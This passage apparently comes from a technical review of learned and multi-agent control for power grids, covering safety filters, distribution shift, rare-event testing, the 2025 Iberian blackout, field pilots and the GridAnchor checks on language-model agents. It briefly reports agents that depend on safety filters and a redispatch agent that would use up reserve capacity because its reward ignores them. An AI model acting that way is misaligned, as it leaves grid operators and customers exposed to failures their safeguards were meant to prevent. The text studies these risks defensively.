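Frequency is better suited to local filters because its rate of change reflects what every generator, customer and other inverter is doing. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, used that rate of change to replace a central calculation. They added the filter to droop control rather than to a learned policy, but an agent's actions would pass through it at the same point.

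Each inverter adds a power correction $z_i$ to its normal output. For the lower frequency limit, the correction follows

$$\epsilon\,\frac{dz_i}{dt}=-z_i+\max\Bigl\{0,\ z_i+k_i\Bigl[-a(\omega_i-\underline{\omega})-\frac{d\omega_i}{dt}\Bigr]\Bigr\}$$

where $\omega_i$ is the local frequency deviation, $\underline{\omega}$ the limit, $k_i$ a gain and $\epsilon$ a short time constant. The square bracket is positive when the frequency is falling faster than the barrier condition permits, and the correction then grows. When the frequency is safe, the correction shrinks back to zero.

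The inverters don't need to communicate during operation, but their gains must jointly keep the largest eigenvalue of $K^{1/2}\Gamma K^{1/2}$ below 2, where $K$ contains the gains and $\Gamma$ describes how strongly power from each inverter changes the rate at which frequency moves at the others. This condition has the same form as the slope limit for voltage. If ten inverters have equal effects and equal gains, each gain can be at most a tenth of what one inverter could use alone. Lower inertia increases $\Gamma$, which reduces the permitted gains further.

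Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed the filters on a much simpler model, then tested them on the New England system with detailed models of the inverters' electronics. In a test with five inverters and five generators, the load suddenly increased by a total of 525 megawatts. Without the filters, the frequency at several inverters fell more than 0.07 hertz below nominal, the limit set for the test. The filters kept it within the limit, both in this case and with seven inverters and three generators. They had to be fast, because violations appeared once the time constant exceeded about 0.012 seconds. The simpler model underestimated these violations. The tests did not include communication or actuation delays, which can destabilise a grid.

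### When no permitted action exists

The optimisation problem may have no solution. If the inverter at 1.07 p.u. can absorb only 0.1 units, the lowest voltage it can reach is 1.06. A common remedy is to let the filter exceed the limit by an amount $s$ and add a large penalty on $s$ to the objective. The filter then always returns an action, in this case full absorption, but the voltage still exceeds the limit. In tests by Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, two inverters similarly ran out of available power, and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit.

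An action can pass a one-step safety check and still leave the controller with no safe option hours later. Suppose a home battery charges from the grid in the morning, when electricity is cheap. The voltage is normal, so a filter that looks one step ahead approves the action. By midday the battery is full, the panels are exporting, and the inverter has no reactive power left to keep the voltage within limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) avoids this by counting an action as safe only if some policy could keep the system within its limits at every later step. Computing the set of safe actions for a large grid with uncertain weather is much harder than checking the next step.

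### When the model or a sensor is wrong

The filter does not catch faulty meter readings. If a meter reads 0.01 p.u. too low, it shows a true voltage of 1.07 p.u. as 1.06. The filter then absorbs only half as much reactive power as necessary, leaving the true voltage at 1.06 while the meter reads 1.05, exactly at the limit.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove a bound on how far the grid can deviate from its ideal path under the frequency filter. Part of the bound shrinks as the filter gets faster, but the part caused by measurement errors remains. Estimating a rate of change also amplifies noise, so the inverters have to smooth the signal, which takes time.

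Errors in the network model can hide a danger completely, as happened with the busbar coupler at Ernestinovo in 2021. Su and colleagues recommend that real systems combine safe learning methods with separate verification, fallback rules or wider operating margins.

### When agents rely on the filter

An agent that trains behind a filter may never learn to act safely. In the single-inverter example, if the agent proposes absorbing 0, 0.1 or 0.19 units, the filter raises the amount to 0.2. All three proposals lead to the same voltage and reward, so training does not favor the one closest to the safe amount. If the filter later fails, the agent may well absorb nothing.

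Gadipudi and colleagues measured this effect with simulated robots. Agents trained using soft actor-critic with a filter collided in 98% of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe proposals and kept near-collisions out of the training data. The researchers then trained agents only on the actions the filter had allowed, and had them imitate its corrections in artificial near-collision states. With local observations, these agents had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, though a few collisions reappeared in much larger teams.

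Voltage agents can learn from a filter in a similar way. Shi and colleagues penalised agents during training for differing from the filter's corrected action, or gave each agent a small extra network that learned the correction from local data. On 33 and 141 buses, both versions ran without the filter and could outperform ordinary agents that used it. On 322 buses, they outperformed ordinary agents without a filter but did worse than those with one. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes an agent trained on corrective actions so that it does not depend only on corrections during operation.

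Agents that have learned the central filter's corrections can work when the filter loses its connection, but they can still make mistakes that a working filter would have caught. The number of interventions indicates how much an agent depends on its filter. After line outages, the shield on the plain switching policy blocked about one action in seven.

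## Weather, changing networks and rare events

A safety filter that uses an outdated network layout can approve an action that overloads a line. Policies also rely on earlier data, because they were trained only on the weather, demand and network layouts in their simulator, and real grids regularly go outside that range.

### What changes, and by how much

Clouds cause some of the fastest changes. *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines a model of a 56-bus Californian feeder with real load and solar data recorded every six seconds. In the worst step, changes in sunshine and demand moved the voltage at one bus by about 3%, more than half the distance between the rated voltage and the limit.

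Slower changes can also be large. On 1 February 2016, as the sun set and evening demand grew, the power that California's grid operator needed from sources other than wind and solar rose by 10,892 megawatts in three hours. Operators can plan for sunset, but a forecast that places a storm front an hour too late will be wrong for all the solar panels under the front at the same time. Extreme weather can also disable many machines at once. In February 2021, cold froze equipment and cut gas supplies at power stations across Texas, and operators had to disconnect up to 20,000 megawatts of demand.

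Operators cannot observe most rooftop solar directly. In the minute before the large disconnections in Spain on 28 April 2025, demand on the distribution networks appeared to rise by about 317 megawatts. In its factual report of October 2025, the expert panel could not tell whether small solar units had switched off or customers had used more power.

Large new loads can also disconnect suddenly. In July 2024, a faulty line in the eastern United States caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres switched to their backup supplies in response, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. NERC's review found that the centres' own protection systems had disconnected them, which the grid operators had not expected.

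The network also changes. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which operators reconfigure distribution grids as often as every hour to balance load or allow maintenance. They add that an operator may lack an up-to-date record of the layout, especially where customers own the solar panels and batteries.

### How these changes defeat a trained policy

An event that occurs on average once in ten years has a 73% chance of being absent from three years of training data. When it does occur, the neural network still returns an action, without indicating that the state is unlike any in its training data. Even an ordinary season can cause errors, as when the voltage agent pushed reactive power the wrong way in winter. A policy with a built-in slope condition still responds in the right direction outside its training range.

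Shared errors are a separate problem because they do not average out. Suppose $N$ homes each have a forecast error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the total error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{N\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If forecasts for 10,000 homes are each typically off by 1 kilowatt, the total error is about 100 kilowatts when the errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the total is about 5.5 megawatts, 55 times as much. A simulator that draws each home's error separately almost never produces a total that large. If home agents have learned to charge their batteries before a cloudy afternoon, one bad forecast makes them all charge at the wrong time.

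Policies that are stable together in an outdated network model can be unstable on the current network. On the feeder with two inverters, where the shared trunk line has a reactance of 0.3 per unit, two equal gains must stay below 2.9. Gains of 2.5 are safe, and each step multiplies a shared voltage error by −0.75. If maintenance forces the operator to supply the two branches through a longer route with a reactance of 0.6, the limit falls to about 1.5, and the same inverters multiply the error by −2.25 at each step. Gains below 1.5 would suit both layouts, but the operator has to know in advance that the second layout is possible.

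### Voltage agents on a changing layout

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *KAN-Enhanced Graph Learning for Active Voltage Control in Dynamic Power Systems*, trained and tested voltage-control agents on simulated networks that change during operation. In the tests, they removed one non-critical line and added another every 50 steps (two and a half hours) on a 33-bus network and every 30 steps on a 141-bus network.

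The method changes MADDPG's critic so that it receives the current wiring diagram and learns how much weight to give each neighbouring agent. A second part, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, learns the shapes of its response curves instead of using fixed ones. The table gives the share of steps in which every bus voltage stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u.

| Method | 33 buses, fixed | 33 buses, changing | 141 buses, fixed | 141 buses, changing |
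|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 98.7% | 98.8% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| MAGRL, an earlier graph method | 93.7% | 88.2% | 74.1% | 69.4% |
| GAMARL, another graph method | 88.2% | 88.2% | 62.4% | 69.5% |
| MADDPG | 85.8% | 86.2% | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Multi-agent PPO | 71.1% | 75.6% | 65.2% | 65.0% |
| A PPO variant from robotics | 68.2% | 76.8% | 64.8% | 68.5% |

The new method kept its score when the layout changed, but so did most of the others. In eight of the twelve comparisons, agents did at least slightly better on the changing network than on the fixed one, so the changes evidently did not make the task much harder. The study did not train agents on one layout and then test them on another, which would be more realistic because operators do not retrain inverters before every repair.

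Giving the critic the wiring diagram clearly helped on 33 buses. Without it, the share of steps in range on the changing network fell to 76.7%. On 141 buses, however, ordinary MADDPG came within three percentage points of the new method, and even the best agents left at least one bus out of range for nearly four hours a day. Only the critic receives the diagram, and in operation each inverter acts on six local measurements, so it can respond to a new layout only when the change affects those measurements.

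### Learning the layout during operation

Yeh and colleagues' controller starts with a range of possible networks and narrows it down while controlling the voltage, so it doesn't need a correct wiring diagram.

The controller uses the linear feeder model without knowing the matrix $X$, which depends on the feeder's layout. An added term $w$ represents the effect of changing load and sunshine.

1. It discards every matrix that cannot explain the measured voltages, given a bound on how large $w$ can be.
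2. From the matrices that remain, it picks the one closest to its previous choice.
3. It calculates a change in reactive power that keeps the predicted voltages within limits, with a margin for changes in load and for errors in the chosen matrix.

If the chosen matrix is close enough to the true one, the margin covers the error and the voltages stay within limits. A violation therefore means that the chosen matrix was too far from the true one. The new measurement rules that matrix out, and the controller must choose another. The set of candidates starts out bounded and only shrinks, so the controller can change its choice only a finite number of times. Yeh and colleagues use this argument to prove that the total number of violations is finite.

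The proven bound is far too large to be useful. With 55 buses below the substation, $X$ has 1,540 independent entries, and the bound for the selection method used in the experiments has more than 2,400 digits. A better selection method would give a vastly smaller bound but takes too long to compute. The proof also assumes that each inverter can supply about ±0.53 megavars. The simulated inverters could supply only ±0.24, so the guarantee did not formally apply to the experiments.

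The controller did much better than the bound in simulations of a full day, divided into 14,400 steps. The results are averages over four starting guesses.

| What the controller knew at the start | Steps with a violation, linear model | Steps with a violation, full equations |
|---|---|---|
| Only a wide range of possible networks | 662 | 16 |
| Also the layout around 14 buses | 917 | 0.5 |
| Also the line data for those buses | 1,086 | 0.5 |
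| The whole network | 88 | 0 |

Sixteen steps last about a minute and a half. The four runs differed widely. The linear model gave worse results, and partial knowledge made them worse still. Even a controller that knew the future would have needed ±0.238 of the available ±0.24 megavars, which left almost no slack.

The method can also detect a new layout. When no candidate matrix fits all the measurements, the layout must have changed, so the controller discards its record and starts again. Yeh and colleagues demonstrated this on the linear model by moving two lines at noon. But each restart brings back the early mistakes. If operators changed the layout every hour and each change caused 16 steps with voltage violations, voltages would be out of range for 38 minutes a day.

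The controller is central and reads voltages from across the feeder. It also worked well when seven buses sent no readings and could not be controlled, but Yeh and colleagues leave a version with separate local controllers to future work.

### Why clean simulations prove little

Suppose a policy fails in any given year with probability $p$, independently of other years. The chance of $n$ years without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

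$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean simulated years | Upper bound on the yearly failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first two rows use the exact formula because $3/n$ is too rough for small $n$. Showing that a policy fails less than once in ten years takes about 30 test years without a failure, or about 47 with one failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a century would take 300 years without a failure. Even that rate might not satisfy an operator with 10,000 feeders, who would expect about 100 failures a year.

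Independent weather data is scarcer than computing time. The simulator of Pan and colleagues covers centuries of operation in little more than a minute, but the 2021 voltage benchmark contains three years of demand data. Replaying those years a hundred times does not create 300 independent years, and an extreme heatwave missing from the original data will be missing from every replay.

The bound also applies only to failures that the simulator can produce. A simulator without voltage dynamics would not show that a policy causes voltage collapse. Simulators of rare events are difficult to check against real events because there are so few of them. *Quantifying cascading power outages during climate extremes considering renewable energy integration* models how hurricanes damage power lines and renewable plants and how the outages then spread. The paper validates its model on Puerto Rico's 2022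 blackout during Hurricane Fiona, which it describes as unique in having complete records of weather-induced outages.

### Looking for failures on purpose

A tester can spend the simulated days where failures are likely. If storms occur on 1% of days, 3,000 random days include about 30 storms, and a clean record bounds the failure rate on storm days at only about 10%. Simulating 3,000 storm days instead brings the bound down to 0.1%. The overall rate is then

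$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{failure}\mid k)$$

where $k$ runs over the types of day. This calculation needs the true frequency of each type, which is uncertain for rare storms and may change with the climate. Ordinary days also need their own tests, because a policy can fail on a mild Sunday with unusually low demand.

Adversarial testing searches for the worst case within stated bounds. On the feeder with two inverters and gains of 2.5, random meter errors with a standard deviation of 1% of the rated voltage make the voltages swing by about 2%. An adversary limited to errors of up to 1% would make both meters read too high in one step and too low in the next. Because each error arrives just as the inverters are correcting the last one, the voltages swing by 7%. The policies are stable in both cases, but random testing would almost never produce the second. With gains of 1, the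 same attack causes swings of only about 0.5%.

Some of the power-network competitions included a simulated opponent that disconnected lines. Such an opponent can expose a weakness in a control policy, but it does not show how often the weakness would matter. It may also waste computation on combinations of outages that could not happen. If it finds nothing, the policy may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

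### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids is relevant to multi-agent control because many devices reacted to the same signal within seconds, although they followed fixed rules rather than learning. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900, all the load on each mainland system, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

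ENTSO-E's 49-member expert panel published its factual report in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026. The sequence below comes from the panel's investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:07 | Power and voltage oscillate at about 0.6 hertz, mainly within the Iberian grid |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | The peninsula swings against the rest of Europe at about 0.2 hertz. Operators reduce exports to France and reconnect lines, which damps the swings but raises the voltage |
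| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage climbs, and small generators start to disconnect |
| 12:32:57 to 12:33:18 | Generators totalling about 2,000 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese systems collapse |

Reconnecting lines raised the voltage because a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power. Reducing the output of solar and wind plants also raised it, because the reactive power of many plants changed with their output. Cutting 500 megawatts from plants that absorbed 0.2 megavars per megawatt removed 100 megavars of absorption. ENTSO-E (2026) lists rapid output reductions among the interacting causes, along with oscillations, gaps in voltage control and different practices for regulating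 voltage. Spain, for example, allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while the usual limit in continental Europe is 420.

The disconnections then caused more disconnections. Whether such a chain stops depends on how many generators are close to their trip settings. Suppose 100 plants have settings spread evenly between 1.08 and 1.12 p.u., and each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 0.0005 p.u. Each disconnection then triggers 1.25 more on average, and the chain runs through the whole group. If the settings were spread between 1.08 and 1.16 p.u., each disconnection would trigger only about 0.6 more, and the chain would usually stop after a few plants. In the extreme case, all the settings are identical, as with the German solar panels that shared a 50.2-hertz threshold, or a fleet of inverters that all run one trained policy.

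ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) makes recommendations to improve system security and coordination between operators. The blackout's causes suggest fixes that need no machine learning, such as adjusting reactive power as the voltage changes, switching voltage-control equipment automatically and widening protection settings.

### Cascades in a zero-emission grid

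Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report for Euronews that the blackout started a political argument over Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, though the government and some experts rejected a link to renewables. A single case cannot show whether grids with more wind and solar have more blackouts.

Titz, Kaiser and colleagues simulated failures across Europe in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, published in *Joule* on 4 December 2026. Their reference scenario has power-sector emissions at 58% of the 1990 level, roughly the same as in 2022, and they lowered emissions step by step to zero.

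1. For each emission level, a model chose the cheapest mix of generation and storage for a year of weather, in three-hour steps. The transmission network stayed the same.
2. It adjusted generation at each step so that the grid met the N−1 rule.
3. The researchers removed two circuits at a time, about 1.1 billion cases per emission level. They recalculated the flows and removed every overloaded line until the overloads stopped or the grid split.
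4. For each separated part, they calculated how fast the frequency would change. They counted the part as blacked out if the rate exceeded 1 hertz per second.

By the swing equation, a part of the grid with a 10-gigawatt imbalance stays below this threshold only if its rotating machines store more than 250 gigawatt-seconds of energy.

| Measure | Change from the reference scenario to zero emissions |
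|---|---|
| Lowest stored energy in the whole system | From 367 to 180 gigawatt-seconds |
| Highest total of power flow times distance | 17% higher |
| Separated parts with under 500 gigawatt-seconds | More than 30 times as many |
| Blackouts of any size after a double failure | About 10 times as many |
| Blackouts that cut off over 80% of demand | About 100 times as many |

Wind farms around the North Sea and solar panels in the south are far from many of their customers, so lines carry more power over longer distances. When the grid splits, the side that was importing power has a shortage and the side that was exporting it has a surplus, and fewer heavy rotors are left to slow the change in frequency. In the low-emission scenarios, for example, losing Italy's solar exports can black out much of the continent.

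These figures describe what happens after two circuits have failed. How often that would happen is still an open question, as In Touch with Science's *How a cleaner power grid could keep the lights on* (2026) points out. A very small probability may still be small after a hundredfold increase. The simulation treats every pair of circuits as equally likely to fail, although two circuits on the same pylons or in the same storm are more likely to fail together.

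The model also leaves out voltage. Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, makes this criticism in SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) and calls it especially relevant after the Iberian blackout. The simulation could not have reproduced the blackout, which Titz and colleagues themselves attribute mainly to voltage problems rather than overloaded lines.

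### Worse, or only different

Titz and colleagues' remedies suggest that the extra risk comes from replacing generators without replacing the services they provided. About 1,000 gigawatt-seconds of additional inertia would bring the largest blackouts in the zero-emission scenario back to the reference level, for about €1.1 billion a year. This inertia could come from synchronous condensers, which are heavy spinning machines that generate no power, or from batteries whose inverters imitate a rotor. The baseline simulation assumes that batteries provide no inertia, although the zero-emission scenario contains far more of them than today's grid. It therefore probably overstates the risk in a grid whose batteries are programmed to provide inertia.

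The alternative is to strengthen lines, which would cost less than €2.5 billion a year. With emissions at 20% of their 1990 level, reinforcing 12 lines would be enough, but operators would have to keep the added capacity free for emergencies. If traders used it, longer transfers could make the grid more fragile again. A redispatch agent whose reward counts only cost and present overloads would also use up the spare capacity, because keeping it free doesn't improve the agent's reward until something fails.

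Evidence from real grids also suggests that renewables don't inevitably make a system unstable. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, notes that Ireland, Denmark and South Australia regularly run with more than 70% wind and solar at a given moment, using fast frequency response, synthetic inertia and voltage support. Ireland is the most useful example, since Denmark can rely on its much larger neighbours. These records show that such grids work on ordinary days, but they are too short to provide much evidence about once-in-a-century events. By the rule of three, even ten years without a blackout are compatible with a yearly blackout risk as high as 26%.

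Spain's renewable plants could have helped in the 2025 Iberian blackout, but Agora argues that technical regulations held them back. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, similarly traces the root cause to institutions and regulatory barriers. Damián Cortinas, president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). Cortinas represents the grid operators, who were responsible for part of that control, so his remark hardly excuses them.

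A solar inverter can support the voltage even at night, when its panels produce no power. With enough batteries and lines, a low-carbon grid could be as robust as today's, but it would depend more on thousands of controllers working well together in conditions that few of them have operated in.

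## From simulation to grids in service

Learned controllers already run real equipment, mostly in buildings and power stations. A few pilots have run on public grids, each using a single agent, and most of the newer tools in control rooms only advise operators. There seems to be no published case of several independently trained agents jointly controlling a public grid, so evidence about how such agents affect one another still comes from theory and simulation.

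### Pilots by grid operators

State Grid, the largest Chinese grid company, installed a reinforcement-learning system in its Jiangsu control centre in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi et al., 2020) describes a single agent for the city of Zhangjiagang's high-voltage grid, which has 45 substations and 12 generators. Every five minutes the agent reads voltages and line flows and chooses voltage settings for the generators. Over six weeks and 7,249 recorded grid states, its settings were valid in 99.41% of cases and cut line losses by 3.64% on average. At least one voltage was out of range in 1,019 of those states, and the agent fully corrected 1,014 of them.

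These figures appear to come from power-flow calculations on real grid states, not from measurements taken after the generators had changed their settings. The researchers also added two more copies of the data and shuffled everything before setting aside 20% for testing. Nearly every test state therefore probably had a copy in the training set, which made the test easier. A separate pilot, still under way in 2020, was meant to let an agent switch voltage-control equipment in a small zone without going through a human operator.

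A newer pilot in Xinchang County, Zhejiang, does act directly. On 12 June 2026, strong sunshine pushed power back from the local network towards the higher-voltage grid. The agent ended the reverse flow by stopping hydropower units and changing how five lines operated, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The company says local consumption of renewable energy has risen by about 32% in a year. New solar panels, different weather or other network changes could explain part of that rise, and the company gives no comparison with a similar county without an agent.

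Other Chinese systems advise people or use methods their operators have not named. China Daily (2025) reports that dispatchers at State Grid Jiaxing use Qihang, a decision aid for the distribution network, and that one of them used it to handle a tripping fault hours after a typhoon in July 2025.

Virtual power plants would be an obvious place for multi-agent control, since they pool many small loads, batteries and generators that an operator can treat as one plant. China's virtual power plants had a maximum adjustable capacity of 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). At a charging station in Chengdu, car owners earned 2 or 3 yuan for each kilowatt-hour they fed back to the grid at summer peaks. A supervisor there said AI would schedule the cars around the range and battery level their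 owners set, but did not specify what kind.

European operators have concentrated on tools that advise their staff. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has one that recommends switching actions for the next day or the coming hours. It uses optimisation and is described in *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024). *Network Topology Optimisation*, a wider survey by Britain's system operator, NESO, found switching tools at least partly in use at 13 transmission operators, with savings of up to $100 million. Usually a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room. Only a handful of operators are trying machine learning. None of the tools handles line-flow, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale.

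RTE, National Grid ESO (NESO's predecessor) and the German operator 50Hertz helped design the *RL2Grid* tests, which run only in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* attributes the limited use of learned controllers on real grids to safety concerns. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a gap between test grids and real ones.

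### Apartments, cooling systems and power stations

The nearest thing to a multi-agent deployment is a four-week trial in eight apartments in February 2023. Gokhale, Tiben and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Coordination*, wanted the apartments' total heating power to follow a signal from a grid operator. For each apartment, a neural network learned from the previous 30 days of data to estimate

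$$A(x,u)=Q(x,u)-V(x)$$

Here $Q(x,u)$ is the energy the apartment will use over the day if its heating is switched to $u$ (on or off) now and then follows the thermostat. $V(x)$ is the energy it will use if the heating follows the thermostat throughout. The difference $A$ is the extra energy the apartment uses because of the intervention.

To raise demand, the system starts with the apartment where $A$ is smallest. In a test with two apartments, the value of $A$ for switching on the heating at about 15:00 was 0.096 in the first and 0.346 in the second. Residents of the first regularly turned up their thermostat at around 17:00, so its heating would soon have come on anyway. A conventional central controller then switched the heating in each apartment on or off every minute to match the requested total, and blocked any action that would have taken a room more than 1 °C from its setting.

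Over ten days, with two 40-minute requests a day, the total followed the shape of the signal but fell short, especially at the second peak. Gokhale and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to having only eight homes. They also conclude that the learned ranking is better than a random one, but they did not test a random ranking. The eight networks learned separately, as multi-agent learners do, but they only ranked homes, and one controller made every decision.

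Su and colleagues collect cases from industry. The cooling agent that DeepMind built for Google's data centres chooses settings every five minutes, and a local control system checks them before applying them. Later trials by the two companies on commercial cooling systems saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two sites. In four Chinese coal-fired plants, a policy trained only on one to two years of records adjusted about 100 control variables and raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52% within an hour. The coal-plant experiments lasted at most an hour and a half.

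| Field case with reinforcement learning | Learned agents | Role | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu control centre | One | Chose settings; direct control was a separate pilot | 3.64% lower line losses, by calculation |
| Xinchang County | One | Acts directly | 32% more local use of renewable energy in a year |
| Eight apartments | Eight rankings | Ranked homes for a central controller | Roughly followed the requested power |
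| Google's commercial cooling trials | One at each site | Acted within safety constraints | 9% and 13% less energy |

A cooling system that performs badly wastes energy or makes a building uncomfortable, and staff can take over. Su and colleagues consider buildings good test beds for this reason. But success in buildings is weak evidence about grids, where one agent's mistake can reach customers hundreds of kilometres away within seconds.

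### Against droop, OPF and model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the established method closest to reinforcement learning. At each step, it uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again with new measurements.

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested each method for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, model predictive control cut the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% and reinforcement learning cut it by 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4% to 31% for model predictive control and about 3% to 38% for reinforcement learning, so the trial does not show which saves more. The reinforcement learning controller also kept the house cooler, which probably accounts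 for some of its saving, and the residents reported discomfort three times.

Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new house would take about six days of engineering work with reinforcement learning and nine with model predictive control (MPC). The two methods overlap, since their learned controller planned with a learned physical model of the house. Before this trial, they could find only 43 days of published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes. More have followed, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), which moves an agent trained on a digital model of an occupied house near Madrid into the house itself.

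| | Droop control | OPF | MPC | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution quality | Often poor for the network as a whole | Best, if the model and data are right | Close to the best, if forecasts are good | Usually between droop and OPF in simulation, sometimes worse than droop |
| Computing time | Almost none | Seconds to minutes on large grids | An optimisation at every step | Milliseconds |
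| Network model in operation | None | Complete and current | Complete and current, plus forecasts | None for the policy, but training and safety filters usually need one |
| Outside normal conditions | Predictable, though perhaps not sufficient | Valid if the model is updated; a solver can report that no solution exists | The same | Always returns an action, with no warning |
| Explanation | A line on a graph | The cost and the limits that bind | The same, plus the plan | Hard, except for curves with one input |

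Speed is the best argument for learned agents on large networks. On a network the size of Britain's, the full alternating-current equations take about 18 times as long to solve as the simplified version, according to NESO. The simplified version is usually within 1–2% of the full one, but the error can reach about 25%, and it only approximates voltage. An agent can train on the full equations beforehand. Once trained, the Jiangsu agent responded in under 20 milliseconds. Learned agents also suit equipment without fast communication. In simulation, inverter curves trained to copy OPF used only local voltage and came much closer to the optimum than droop did.

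Many grid decisions do not need an answer in milliseconds. An operator switching a substation has minutes, and conventional software is getting faster. LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026) describes how TenneT cut its grid security calculations from minutes to seconds with a platform it built in five months on open-source software. An optimiser can also use a new network layout as soon as somebody enters it, whereas NESO lists fragility to network changes among the weaknesses of machine learning. Su and colleagues, who favour reinforcement learning for many tasks, still recommend OPF and MPC for core dispatch and for systems with accurate models. They also advise against learned agents for protection relays, which must respond within milliseconds to every possible fault.

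For now, learned agents have their best prospects on distribution networks, where the operator often lacks an accurate model, there are many devices, and the agents would replace a fixed control curve. On transmission grids, they have to outperform an optimiser that already has good data.

### From replay to limited control

Su and colleagues propose using learned control first in buildings, microgrids and demand response, then for dispatch and voltage on regional grids, and only later for frequency stability and restoration after a blackout. They place current deployments at the beginning of this sequence. Within each step, a new agent can gain authority gradually.

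Engineers can first test the agent on old records by giving it recorded grid states and calculating what its actions would have done, much as in Jiangsu. This shows whether the agent can handle real data, including missing or implausible readings. But the record contains only states that followed from the operators' own decisions. If the agent would have charged a battery in the morning and the operators did not, the record does not show what the grid's state would have been that afternoon.

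In shadow operation, the agent runs live beside human operators, who log its proposals but carry out their own decisions. This tests the data links and delays, and shows how often experienced operators would disagree with the agent. A year of five-minute decisions gives 105,120 proposals, but perhaps only a few of them come during emergencies. Shadow operation also cannot reveal group instability. The two inverters with a gain of 4 in the earlier example are stable alone but unstable together. In shadow operation, each would propose a sensible correction at every step, and the voltage would never oscillate because neither correction would reach the grid.

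Limited authority is the first stage at which agents can affect one another. Suppose an operator allows each inverter to move the voltage on a street by at most 0.005 p.u. One inverter can do little harm, but ten pushing the same way can move the voltage by 0.05 p.u., the full distance from the rated voltage to the limit. The cap therefore has to apply to their combined effect. A pilot would reveal this problem if it placed all ten agents on one feeder, but not if it spread them across ten feeders.

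Operators should also test the fallback by deliberately disconnecting the agents on a quiet day and checking that droop control takes over. If a communication failure returns every inverter on a feeder to droop control at once, the switch itself disturbs the grid. Su and colleagues suggest that agents forecast the next states and store commands ahead of time, so that a short delay does not leave equipment without instructions.

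Few rare events occur during any of these stages. A year of limited control without a failure, like a year of simulation without one, does not rule out a high yearly failure rate. The case for giving controllers wider authority therefore has to combine field evidence with stability proofs and stress tests in simulation.

### Language-model agents and their messages

Researchers are also bringing language models into grid operation. One design combines a GPT-based agent with reinforcement learning so that real-time OPF follows instructions given in ordinary language. Another uses several agents to help language models complete power-system simulations. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) cites both and studies what happens when such agents depend on one another's output.

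Bahi and Masrur's system has three agents that work in sequence every 15 minutes. The first forecasts demand and renewable output, the second estimates the voltage at every bus, and the third, a small language model, controls batteries and curtails generation. Each agent treats the others' numbers as measurements. Bahi and Masrur call a number a hallucination if it differs from the physical value by more than a tolerance, such as 0.01 p.u. for a voltage. GridAnchor checks the agents' messages before anything reaches the equipment.

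1. It compares the agents' numbers with one another, with meter readings and with a linear model of the feeder. If the forecast implies 1.03 p.u. at a bus and the meter there also reads 1.03, an estimate of 1.00 stands out.
2. A neural network turns the mismatches into a score for each number, and GridAnchor compares the score with those of correct messages. If 9 of 999 correct messages score at least as high, the chance of a false alarm is $(9+1)/(999+1)=1\%$.
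3. If nothing looks suspicious, the action goes ahead. Otherwise GridAnchor identifies the agent where the error began, corrects the suspicious numbers and asks the later agents again.
4. If the new action still looks wrong, a safety filter corrects it, with a margin.

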